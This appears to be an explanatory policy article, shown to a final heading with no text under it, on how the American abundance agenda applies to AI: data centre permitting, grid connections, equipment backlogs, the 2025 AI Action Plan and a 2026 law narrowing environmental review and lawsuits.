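# The abundance agenda as a policy for artificial intelligence

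## What the abundance agenda is and how AI became part of it

The abundance agenda is a programme in American politics for solving public problems by increasing supply. Its supporters argue that rents, power bills and medical costs are high largely because rules and procedures stop people from building, and that government should remove those obstacles and then build, or help others build. Its main subjects have been housing, energy and transport. Artificial intelligence became part of the agenda later, mostly because AI runs in large data centres that use a lot of electricity, and in the United States both the buildings and their power supply need permission. Some supporters also think AI itself should advance as fast as possible, while others doubt that it is doing people much good. Part of the agenda is already law in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in June 2025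 that cut back the state's environmental review act to make housing easier to build.

### The argument and where it came from

*Abundance* (Klein and Thompson, 2025), the book that made the agenda famous, came out in March 2025. Klein and Thompson argue that "we need to build and invent more of what we need" and that America has chosen its shortages of homes, clean power and medical discoveries. Both are liberal journalists, and they direct most of their criticism at other liberals.

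Klein and Thompson argue that Democrats have spent decades subsidising demand through insurance subsidies, housing vouchers and college grants. The extra money increases supply where suppliers can respond, but where they can't, because a city forbids new flats or too few doctors are in practice, it raises prices or lengthens the queue. They cite the median home price, which rose from 2.2 times average annual income in 1950 to 6 times in 2020, and family health premiums, which rose from $5,791 in 1999 to $23,968 in 2023. These figures show that prices rose, but not how much of the rise came from rules. Comparisons between places are better evidence. The United States has about 425 dwellings per thousand people, against roughly 470 across the developed world and nearly 600 in France and Italy. Texas leads the country in building renewable power, as Thompson told DiResta, Frazier and colleagues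 (2025) in *Derek Thompson on Abundance and a New Political Order*, although climate is not a main concern for most of its legislators.

The rules arose after the Second World War, when builders polluted air and water, Congress responded with environmental laws, and citizens gained new ways to sue. Klein and Thompson think those laws did real good but now also block clean energy projects that the climate needs. They want government to pay for risky inventions that markets won't fund, not to shrink. Thompson's favourite example is Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that backed several COVID vaccines at once and cleared obstacles down to the special glass for the vials. He told DiResta and colleagues that having "explicit goals" separates him from libertarians. The book's position is that redistribution is important but not enough.

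Much of this predates the book. The pro-housing movement, whose members call themselves YIMBYs ("yes in my backyard"), grew up in San Francisco in the 2010s out of frustration with how hard the city made it to build. Thompson calls its work "utterly formative". In a September 2021 New York Times column, Klein argued more broadly for supply-side progressivism, which means pursuing progressive goals by producing more, rather than only helping people pay for things. The phrase "abundance agenda" first appeared in a January 2022 *Atlantic* article by Thompson, according to Brink Lindsey's *Abundance of what?*, a November 2025 essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank close to the movement. Lindsey also describes a parallel movement that uses more right-wing language, called the progress movement or "progress studies". It took off in 2019, when the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur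 Patrick Collison called for a new science of progress, after a decade of worry that productivity and invention had slowed.

### Left, centre and right

People with such different starting points agree on less than the shared name suggests. In *Varieties of Abundance*, a 2025 essay also from Niskanen, the political scientist Steven Teles describes six versions of the idea, from the political left to the right. Their supporters agree only on what causes scarcity. They blame incumbents, such as homeowners and licensed professions, who organise to keep newcomers out, and procedures that have left government unable to do complicated jobs quickly.

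On the left, what Teles calls Red Plenty would free the public sector from its own red tape so that it can plan, own and build on a large scale, with union labour. Cascadian Abundance, named after the Pacific Northwest, would move very quickly to green energy and dense cities and leave fossil fuels in the ground. Liberal Abundance, where Teles places Klein and Thompson, is nearer the centre and combines markets, social insurance and an ambitious but repaired state. He puts it next to a version for moderate Democrats, who support every form of energy and want a firmer line on crime and the border.

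On the right, Abundance Dynamism is close to libertarianism, though its adherents want the smaller state to be strong and well paid. They worry that redistribution uses money government should invest, but some would accept a universal basic income if it won public consent to freer markets. Teles places Dark Abundance among the technology-minded parts of the Trump coalition. Its supporters want to tear down existing institutions and replace them. They fear falling behind China and see leadership in AI as a tool of foreign policy.

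AI has a role in only three of the six versions, and the role differs in each. Red Plenty might use it to do the coordinating that prices do in a market economy. Dynamists expect it to make civil servants more productive, so that fewer are needed. Teles finds the belief that AI should accelerate, mainly with private capital and for reasons of national power, only in Dark Abundance. He presents his categories as ideal types, partly to imagine where the movement will go, so they describe positions but don't show how many people hold each one. Still, they show that a demand for the fastest possible AI can't be attributed to the movement as a whole.

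### AI in the book, and doubts about it

*Abundance* opens by imagining a morning in 2050. Power is clean and almost free, drones deliver medicines made in orbit, and AI, together with labour rights and economic reforms, has reduced poverty and shortened the working week without cutting pay. The profits of AI "are shared" because people's collective knowledge went into making it. Klein and Thompson present this as a good outcome but don't forecast that AI will produce it unaided. A few pages later they warn that the same technologies could speed up inequality and despair without fair policies. They list housing, transportation, energy and health as the building blocks of the future, but not AI.

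Thompson's interview supports the same conclusion. Kevin Frazier, one of the hosts, asked Thompson what was on his agenda. Frazier mentioned that Klein had been writing that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) might arrive within a year or so and that the country was not ready. Thompson named two priorities: a right to build any housing that meets the code, and public programmes that spend their money on what Congress voted for.

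Lindsey, at the Niskanen Center, is sceptical. He sees the movement as a return to the physical world after decades in which the digital one absorbed the country's talent, and he fears that commercial pressure is turning chatbots into one more source of "mass brain rot". By his test, something belongs on the agenda if it is a core input to the economy or to a family's budget and an identifiable bottleneck is holding it back. Power plants and transmission lines pass easily. Data centres pass if AI has become such an input, which Lindsey's worries call into question. The models themselves are a harder case, because it isn't obvious that any rule is keeping them scarce.

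### Data centres, environmental review and the grid

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Planners measure its size by the power it draws. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, roughly what 800 American homes use on average. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

The largest sites exist because of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. To train one, a developer runs an enormous body of text and other data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, a little at a time. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and learns from 20 trillion tokens. Then

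6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than 9,000 years for this. A hundred thousand of them would finish in about five weeks and would draw about 140 MW throughout, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. Developers have found that bigger training runs generally produce more capable models, so they keep building bigger sites. They also need additional chips to run the finished model for users.

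Two procedures recur in proposals to build such sites faster. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve, fund or build it. If those effects would be significant, the agency must write a long environmental impact statement. A "categorical exclusion" lets the agency skip the detailed study for kinds of action that normally have no significant effects.

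Interconnection is the set of studies, upgrades and agreements that a power plant or large customer must complete before connecting to the grid. Applicants often wait in a queue, and the grid operator may require expensive new equipment before connecting them.

### What the proposals of 2025 asked for

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain. Two of the responses, dated 14 and 15 March, came from organisations whose names or networks tie them to abundance. Klein and Thompson's book went on sale a few days later. Groups with similar instincts about building were already applying them to AI, so the movement did not derive its AI policy from the book.

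Chilson and Smith (2025) wrote *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, but signed the views as their own, not necessarily the Institute's. One of their two requests was lighter regulation of AI itself. State legislators were considering more than 700 AI bills, and Chilson and Smith wanted the federal government to override restrictive ones, withhold some funding from states that passed them, and limit developers' liability when somebody else misuses a general-purpose model. They also wanted developers who followed a set of light-touch practices to be exempt from other requirements.

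The remaining requests, on energy, were to give new power plants and new large customers a grid connection within one year, limit NEPA reviews to direct and foreseeable environmental effects, and loosen nuclear radiation standards. In support, Chilson and Smith report that agencies needed 2.2 years for the median environmental impact statement they finished in 2024, against a legal limit of two, and that the average was 3.8 years. The typical statement therefore overran only slightly, and some very slow ones pulled up the average. Chilson and Smith also report that Texas added 25 GW of generation from 2021 to 2023, while PJM, the grid operator in much of the eastern United States, added 15. They credit the Texan practice of connecting plants first and cutting their output when lines are full. That may well be right, but Texas also has plenty of wind, sun and open land, and comparing two totals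 can't separate these causes.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opened in 2022 with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy and a grant programme of Cowen's, wanted faster AI development with conditions attached. IFP (2025) says its purpose is to "accelerate and shape" technological progress. It proposes that the government create Special Compute Zones, where developers could quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW with faster permits, priority for scarce equipment and help with financing. In return, the companies would have to protect their models against the best foreign hackers. IFP argues that they won't do this on their own, because a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't will fall behind. The submission also calls for a large research effort on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and for government tests of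 models' national security capabilities. Unlike Chilson and Smith, who don't discuss immigration, IFP wants measures to attract top AI researchers to the United States.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* also proposed Special Compute Zones for clusters above 5 GW. The foundation had hosted the movement's 2024 conference with IFP and Niskanen. But it wanted to remove the clean-energy and carbon-capture requirements that the Biden administration had attached to AI infrastructure, and it considered the matter urgent enough for emergency powers. Klein and Thompson, by contrast, say that the need to decarbonise the economy was a large part of why they wrote their book. Parts of the movement can therefore agree on faster permitting but disagree about what should be built.

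The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. *White House unveils sweeping AI action plan to remake grid* (Marshall, 2025) counted 90 policy actions in it. The plan's summary describes a race for "global dominance" and sorts the measures into innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. Three executive orders came with the plan. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that one of them dealt with permits for data centres.

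The plan's measures, reproduced in AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), overlap a good deal with what the abundance groups had requested. Agencies are to write new categorical exclusions for data centres, offer federal land and connect dependable power plants as quickly as possible. They should also keep AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, but without interfering with "prudent" laws. The plan combines acceleration with safety testing. Chilson and Smith had wanted the federal AI Safety Institute turned into a plain standards body, but its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was given the task of testing frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The plan contains no measure on skilled immigration, which IFP had pressed for and which Klein and Thompson favour. It proposes instead to train Americans as electricians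 and technicians.

None of this means the plan came from the book. Thompson had accused the same administration of demolishing government in his March interview. The two sides share some tools, and critics who suspect the whole movement of serving industry tend to conflate the two sides.

### Three speeds

"Faster AI" can mean at least three things, and the documents of 2025 mix them freely.

The proposed one-year limit on grid connections concerns construction speed, which is how fast companies and utilities build data centres and the power plants and lines that serve them.

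Adoption speed is how fast people and organisations take up AI that already exists. It rises when a hospital lets its doctors use a diagnostic model this year instead of in five years. The Action Plan (text at AGORA) says the bottleneck is slow uptake in large organisations, not necessarily the availability of models. It attributes the delay in health care to distrust, complicated regulation and unclear standards. Its remedies include places where firms can try out AI tools under a regulator's supervision.

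Frontier speed is how fast the most capable models improve. Making developers wait for outside tests before training a stronger model would reduce frontier speed, while federal funding for research into new kinds of models, which the plan also recommends, would increase it.

An argument for one of these speeds may not support another. If a grid operator takes years over a study that could take months, that is a good reason to speed up the study, whether the applicant is a data centre or a steel mill. But the delay has no bearing on whether the next frontier model should arrive in six months or three years. If hospitals are slow to adopt the models they can already buy, a stronger model won't by itself make them faster. Someone can consistently want faster adoption and slower frontier development. Some writers defend fast frontier development for its own sake, but their case depends on claims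 about risk and benefit that studies of permit delays can't support.

The speeds affect each other, however. A 5 GW cluster that opens two years early gives its owner two more years of training runs, so a law on permits and power lines can push the frontier forward even if it has no provisions about the frontier. IFP built its proposal around this link: the government would grant faster permits in exchange for better security. Legislators could attach other conditions in the same way, and they have the most leverage before the permit is issued.

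## Finding out what holds up data centre construction

A faster permit makes a data centre open sooner only if the project is waiting for the permit. Most steps in a large project happen at the same time. For example, the developer seeks planning permission while the utility studies the grid connection and a factory builds the transformers. The data centre can open when the slowest chain of steps, which project managers call the critical path, is finished. Speeding up any other chain does not change the opening date. The critical path differs from site to site.

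Construction is seldom the slow part of delivering a data centre. Sightline Climate (2026), a market data firm, puts typical construction at 12 to 18 months, and Harvard's Belfer Center allows 18 to 24 for the largest sites. Yet *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) notes that it can take more than four years to get from buying land to delivering a data centre. It was published by SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual sites through permit filings and satellite images. Much of the extra time goes on obtaining permission, power and equipment.

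### Land, zoning and federal review

Cities and counties control the first step, issuing the zoning, building, noise, traffic and grading permits that LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, lists for a typical project. There are no good national figures on how long this takes, but Knuhtsen and colleagues followed one case in Texas. The developer CloudBurst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos in February 2025 and broke ground on a first 50 MW that November. The county approved the project in April 2026, fourteen months after the announcement. Developers can apply for power and order equipment during those months, so zoning doesn't necessarily delay a project by the full time it takes. Local opposition can also end a project.

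Federal review is rarer, because NEPA governs only what federal agencies do. A private company that builds on private land with its own money usually gives them nothing to review. NEPA would apply if the project used federal funding or federal land, or needed a permit to fill wetlands, according to Legal Planet's *Data Center Permitting* (2025). Under President Trump's executive order of July 2025, agencies now presume that federal aid below half of a project's cost doesn't trigger a review. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) also found that data centres typically fall under state and local siting rules. No agency seems to publish a count of data centres that went through NEPA review, so it is hard to say exactly how rare this is.

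Their power supplies need federal approval more often. States approve most power plants and transmission lines, but a federal agency has to license a new or restarted nuclear reactor, a private hydroelectric dam or a pipeline in the interstate gas system. Anything built across federal land needs federal permission too. Power lines and pipelines that cross rivers or wetlands may also need approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, which mostly gives it through general permits written in advance. A gas plant on private land, fed by a pipeline within one state, may need no federal siting approval.

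The best counts are for wind and solar farms. *Most Renewable Projects Overcome Lawsuits and Move Through Federal Review Faster*, from Resources for the Future, reports that 10% of the solar capacity and 3.7% of the wind capacity installed between 2010 and 2023 went through NEPA review. When an agency does review an energy project, the review is usually brief. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), written for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, found that 91% of about 32,000 energy-related reviews were categorical exclusions, which take days or weeks. The law allows one year for an environmental assessment, the middle level of review, and two years for a full impact statement. Many impact statements take longer than that. Resources for the Future gives averages of 26 months for solar, 43 for wind and 54 for projects of all kinds.

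The 91% figure needs careful reading because it counts decisions rather than gigawatts, so a small job counts as much as a major power line. The data are also thin for the Army Corps and for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas. A campus with its own gas supply may well have to deal with both agencies.

A federal review can hold up a large data centre, as it has Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that customers would have the campus in the first half of 2027. It had planned to power the site with gas turbines, but switched to fuel cells in April after state regulators doubted that the turbines' emissions would stay under the limit in the permit applications. The campus still needed a new gas pipeline, and the pipeline company had applied to FERC under a shortened procedure. FERC's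 staff objected that the state's historic preservation office hadn't signed off, and in May the agency opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, a delay of about two years. Lighter NEPA requirements might not have prevented the delay, however, because New Mexico's land office had already refused the pipeline a route across state land.

### The wait for a grid connection

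A data centre that needs several hundred megawatts usually connects directly to the high-voltage transmission system. The utility or grid operator first studies whether the network can serve it on the hottest afternoons and coldest nights of the year. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt explain in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026) that the grid has spare capacity in most other hours. If the study finds a risk at the peak, the customer must wait until somebody builds the missing line or power plant. The Belfer Center estimates that high-voltage upgrades take 7 to 10 years, including planning and approval. States have traditionally overseen the connection of large loads, meaning customers big enough to need their own grid planning, but in June 2026 FERC ordered six grid operators to show that their rules for such customers are adequate.

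Estimates of the wait for a grid connection vary. The consultancy KPMG gives up to four years. *Large Load Reform*, by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, gives up to seven in some regions, and Knuhtsen and colleagues give 7 to 10 in several metropolitan areas. These are mostly upper limits, but people easily mistake them for typical waits. In 2024 Dominion, the utility in northern Virginia, warned that new requests above 100 MW could take up to seven years, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups*. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* gives seven years as the average for a 100 MW connection, but this may be Dominion's upper limit misreported as an average.

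Power plants also wait in queues to connect to the grid, which matters to data centres because a utility that is short of supply can't take on a huge customer until new plants connect. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the July 2026 edition of *Queued Up*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual survey of the queues, 2,061 GW of generation and storage was waiting at the end of 2025, down 10% in a year. The median project took well over three years to get from its request to a signed connection agreement, and more than five to start operating. Advanced Energy United (2026), a trade association, puts the median time in the queue at 60 months in 2025, up from 20 in 2005. The queues have since shortened somewhat, to 1,919 GW by the end of June, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026).

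Most of these plants will never be built. Of the capacity for which developers requested a connection between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. The laboratory notes that a project also needs land, permits, a buyer for its power, equipment and finance. The queue delays good projects, but it also contains projects with other problems that stay there until their developers withdraw them.

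### Turbines, transformers, crews and chips

Permitting reform doesn't shorten the wait for power equipment, because manufacturers control the supply. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, had a backlog of that size in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports lead times of three years or more at Siemens Energy. The company's later outlook, reported in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026), suggests that waits won't shorten soon. Lawson and colleagues estimate that a gas plant takes one to three years to build, but that depends on having the turbine.

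Data centres that rely on the grid still need transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which controls and isolates circuits. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of over a year for most critical items, while GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have their main production lines booked for three to four years. Bushings, a small transformer part, now take three to five years to arrive. Factories need two or three years to expand. Large developers shorten the delay by ordering before construction starts, so that they wait for equipment while they get permits and build. For on-site power systems, they commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue, which smaller firms may not be able to afford.

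Labour affects how long construction takes. Developers in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI and its partners have a very large campus, pay inflated wages and house workers on site, and some now buy prefabricated sections so that they need fewer workers. Builders have still become faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which uses satellite images of 138 American projects due in 2025, reports that the median build was five months shorter than before, though this counts only projects that broke ground. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a finding by the research institute Epoch AI that gigawatt sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build.

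The cooling and electrical systems can take longer than the shell. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver a 50 MW building for the cloud company Nebius in four months. Late suppliers added two months and the interior work added more, so the building took ten or eleven months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast.

Chips and their racks go in last. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. The developer can order chips while the building goes up, but switching to a different chip may require changes to the building. Core Scientific gave this as one reason for its delays in Denton, Texas. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Lenders and investors have no standard timetable for financing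 a site. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* identifies late power, not a lack of capital, as the main problem, but Epoch AI expects finance to be difficult for projects as large as OpenAI's Stargate.

### How many of the planned data centres are real

Whether power and equipment stay this scarce depends on how much companies build, and forecasts differ widely. American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, 4.7% of the national total. Lawson and colleagues cite two 2026 forecasts of their use in 2030. A Department of Energy study projects 521 to 843 TWh, and the Electric Power Research Institute projects roughly 380 to 790. The lowest and highest figures are about 460 TWh apart, more than twice what the country's data centres used in 2024.

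Requests to utilities are an even worse guide. Developers often announce several projects at once to see which can get permits and power first, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed this year* (2026), so one intended data centre can appear as several. In April 2026, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing more than 410 GW of large-load requests, nearly five times the record demand of about 85 GW. Over 87% came from data centres. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW as phantom demand, which would still leave about 45 GW of data centres, more than half the Texan record. Speculative filings slowed after a state law introduced a minimum study fee of $100,000 and required applicants to prove that they control the site, so rules of this kind can shorten a queue without changing environmental law.

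Press announcements mislead in much the same way. Sightline Climate counted at least 16 GW due worldwide in 2026, with only about 5 GW under construction, and expected 30 to 50% of the large projects to run late. News outlets reported this as half of American data centres facing delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which has an interest in the dispute because it sells a competing forecast, object that Sightline's list includes many speculative projects that were never going to open in 2026, and that two cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction. But SynMax, which also sells data, found a large gap too. Developers claimed over 30 GW for 2026, but only about 10 GW looked likely to open.

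A cancelled announcement is poor evidence of a bottleneck, because the developer may have had no tenant, no equipment on order and no connection agreement, in which case a permit wasn't what held the project up. Electricity demand is still growing. Grid operators in many regions lowered their forecasts for summer 2026 because large customers were connecting more slowly than expected, but the body that oversees grid reliability expected peak demand to be 11 GW higher than the year before.

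### One campus, two timelines

Take a 1 GW campus on federal land, where an impact statement must come before construction. Suppose the review takes 24 months, the legal limit, and construction another 24, the top of the Belfer Center's range. Allow 36 months to order, deliver and install the large electrical equipment, which is on the quick side given order books of three to four years. The developer places that order and applies for a grid connection on the day the review starts. Then, in months from that day,

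opening = max(review + construction, equipment, connection).

In the first version, the grid has spare capacity nearby, and the assumed connection time is 36 months. In the second, the connection takes 84 months, the seven years that Majkut and colleagues report for some regions. In both versions, the reform halves the review to 12 months.

| Months from the start | Review on the critical path | Connection on the critical path |
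|---|---|---|
| Review, then construction | 24 + 24 = 48 | 24 + 24 = 48 |
| Equipment | 36 | 36 |
| Grid connection | 36 | 84 |
| Opening before the reform | 48 | 84 |
| Opening after the reform | 36 | 84 |
| Months saved | 12 | 0 |

Even in the first version, abolishing the review would save at most 12 months, because the data centre would still have to wait for its equipment and connection.

The calculation assumes that the steps don't depend on each other, but sometimes they do. If lenders refuse to pay for equipment until the review is over, the first campus opens after 60 months, and the reform cuts that to 48. If the second campus is waiting for a power line that crosses federal land, part of the 84 months is review, so a faster review could help. Judging a reform therefore requires knowing what each step is waiting for, as well as how long it takes.

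### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

The clearest sign that something other than permitting is holding up a project is that it has its approvals and still can't open. Large data centres typically take more than a year to get power after securing their permits, according to Latitude Media. Among power plants, 536 GW of the capacity in the grid connection queues already has a draft or signed connection agreement, and developers withdraw more than 40% of capacity even after signing. Most of the wind, solar and geothermal projects that Resources for the Future followed took over five years to become fully operational, far longer than the average review of a solar project.

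Developers' spending is another clue. A company that pays a deposit for a place in a factory's queue evidently expects the factory to be slow. By one count that Lawson and colleagues cite, a quarter of planned data centre capacity is meant to have its own power supply, though only about 2% of that supply was running by mid-2026. ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules* reports that Microsoft told FERC timely access to power was the industry's biggest obstacle. This is weaker evidence than the spending, because Microsoft was commenting on a proposal to speed up connections and had a reason to say so.

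If review is the constraint instead, the equipment is in storage, the utility is ready to connect and the agency's file is still open. Officials could check by recording when every large project gets its last permit, its main equipment and its first power. They could then compare these dates before and after the new permitting law. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) describes the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Congress passed on 1 December 2026 and which narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. If reviews get a year shorter but the wait between the last permit and first power gets a year longer, the reviews weren't what held the projects up.

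## Shortening environmental review and lawsuits

BAAJA, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, tightens the deadlines for environmental reviews and removes most of a court's power to act on a bad one. Four senators introduced it on 30 September as S. 5653. The Senate later put a revised text into a House bill, H.R. 2347, which became law. The revision softened several provisions, so commentary written in October may be out of date.

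### How a review runs, and how a lawsuit could stop a project

An agency first decides whether NEPA applies, which it does if the agency is about to take a "major federal action", such as granting a power line a route across federal land. If NEPA applies, the agency looks for a categorical exclusion that fits and checks that nothing unusual about the site, such as a protected species, rules it out. If no exclusion applies, the agency usually writes an environmental assessment, which ends either in a finding that the effects won't be significant or in a decision to write a full impact statement.

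For a full statement, the agency publishes a notice of intent and asks the public what to study. It then issues a draft that compares the project with alternatives, including not building it. People comment on the draft, and the agency answers them in a final statement before publishing its decision. NEPA doesn't require the agency to choose the least harmful option. Courts had long read the law this way, and a Senate bill, the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), would make this explicit by adding that nothing in NEPA "mandates a particular outcome".

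NEPA doesn't give anyone a right to sue, so opponents of a project sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. They argued that the agency had overlooked a serious effect or a reasonable alternative. A judge could halt construction during the case with a preliminary injunction if the opponents were likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. At the end of the case, a judge who found the review unlawful could cancel the permit that depended on it (vacatur). Work could then resume only after the agency fixed the review and approved the project again. The judge could instead send the review back to the agency to fix but leave the permit in force.

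The time opponents had to sue depended on the project, so published accounts of the old limit differ. Most NEPA cases fell under the six-year limit for civil suits against the federal government in section 2401(a) of title 28 of the US Code. Congress had already set shorter limits of two years for large projects enrolled in a permitting programme under the FAST Act of 2015 and 150 days for highways.

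### Earlier attempts to speed things up

Congress first put deadlines into NEPA itself in the *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023*, a law passed mainly to raise the federal debt limit. The act set the current limits of one and two years, capped most impact statements at 150 pages, and let developers go to court when an agency was late.

The Supreme Court then narrowed what a review has to cover. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned a planned railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. An appeals court had cancelled the approval, partly because it found that the review hadn't adequately examined the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the agency didn't have to study the effects of those separate activities. It also told judges to give agencies "substantial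 deference" on what a review covers and how thoroughly.

The House passed the SPEED Act in December 2025. It contained the main ideas BAAJA later took up: a 150-day limit on suits, a requirement that challengers have commented, and an end to cancelling permits over flawed reviews. It would also have made it harder for agencies to withdraw permits. The copy of the bill at Bill Sponsor required an agency to first give the permit holder a detailed explanation, its legal authority and its evidence.

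### What BAAJA does to reviews

Some of the new provisions let agencies avoid a long review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), which summarises the bill as introduced, an agency may combine two or more exclusions to cover one project, such as one for a substation and another for its access road. It may also rely on a state or tribal review that does the same job as a NEPA review. Other agencies must accept the lead agency's choice of the level of review. The bill also adds exclusions for putting better wires on existing power lines and for upgrading existing gas pipelines, which the R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) calls appropriate. These projects mostly use land that is already developed, so the case for a lighter review is fairly strong.

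The environmental lawyer David Bookbinder's memo *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), which criticizes the September text, describes other provisions that press officials to meet deadlines. If an agency misses a deadline, the senior career staff responsible must spend at least half their working week fixing the delay, and the head of the agency may not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business. Developers can also enforce the deadlines in court.

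Under a less noticed change, agencies don't have to consider research published after they announce that they are preparing a review. Bookbinder (2026) objects in *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* that an agency could ignore a study even if it came out before the comment period closed. The provision prevents new papers from restarting a nearly finished analysis, but a much later cut-off could achieve that too.

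### What BAAJA does to lawsuits

Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes the main terms of the signed law. Opponents have 150 days to challenge a review, and only those who took part in the public comment period may sue. A court that finds a review unlawful can only return it to the agency, and the project keeps its permit while the agency corrects the review.

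Under the September text, challengers could raise in court only the issues they had raised in their own comments, whereas before they could rely on anybody's. They also had to show "direct harm", which the bill did not define. Bookbinder knows of only two other federal laws with a comparable rule on comments, the Federal Power Act and the Natural Gas Act, and says the rule has caught people unprepared under both. If a fishing club commented only on water and a neighbour commented on noise, the club could not sue over the agency's answer on noise, even if that answer was badly wrong and the neighbour could not afford a lawyer.

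Preliminary injunctions are no longer available for NEPA violations. Opponents can still seek one under another law, but the September text required them to show a "substantial likelihood" of winning, a higher standard than before. Most NEPA cases now start in a federal appeals court instead of a trial court. The appeals court in Washington hears challenges to gas and power projects that come under the main federal energy statutes, and the appeals court for the project's region hears nearly everything else, according to *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, from the Democrats on the two Senate committees that handled the bill (ENR and EPW).

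The 150-day limit on filing suit may not be the law's most important change, although it is the one in the headlines. Bookbinder, who opposes the law, doesn't think the limit is much of a problem. People who followed a review know whether they want to sue, and those who hope to stop construction file quickly anyway. They also need only a one-page petition to start a case in an appeals court. The limit probably helps developers most because lenders will know within five months whether a NEPA suit is coming.

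### Water, wildlife, historic places and permanent permits

BAAJA also changes several other laws under which big projects need approval. Section 401 of the Clean Water Act requires a state to certify that a project needing a federal permit will meet the state's water standards. States have used this power to stop fossil fuel projects. Under BAAJA, a state that refuses must be able to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that no reasonable condition would make the project acceptable. The state doesn't face this burden when someone challenges its decision to grant a certificate. Bookbinder adds that gas pipelines and power lines are almost entirely exempt from certification. The revised text restores some state power by letting states refuse incomplete applications and decide which conditions their water standards require.

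The Army Corps of Engineers' nationwide general permits for work in wetlands and rivers, which pipeline developers often use, now last ten years instead of five. According to Bookbinder, a court that finds a wetland permit defective can order a remedy only if there is an imminent and substantial danger to health or the environment.

The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to consult federal wildlife experts before they approve a project that might threaten a listed species. BAAJA allows the Interior Department to delegate this consultation to a state. Bookbinder expects the Endangered Species Act to have no practical effect in states that don't want to protect species. The revision added two safeguards. The first protects developers, who may choose to deal with the federal experts instead. The second requires the Secretary to take consultation back from a state that does it badly.

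The National Historic Preservation Act requires agencies to weigh harm to historic places, including places important to tribes. An agency may now go ahead against the advice of state and tribal preservation officers if it finds that "other considerations" matter more, and courts generally can't review that finding.

The most disputed part of the law concerns project certainty and has little to do with reviews. With some exceptions, section 1401 bars agencies from revoking, suspending or substantially changing a permit that was in effect on or after 6 November 2026. The next section lets developers claim compensation if an agency has refused projects of their type in bad faith. Supporters wanted to stop administrations from cancelling projects they dislike, whether pipelines or wind farms. Critics expect permits granted now to remain fixed for decades.

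### How much delay lawsuits cause

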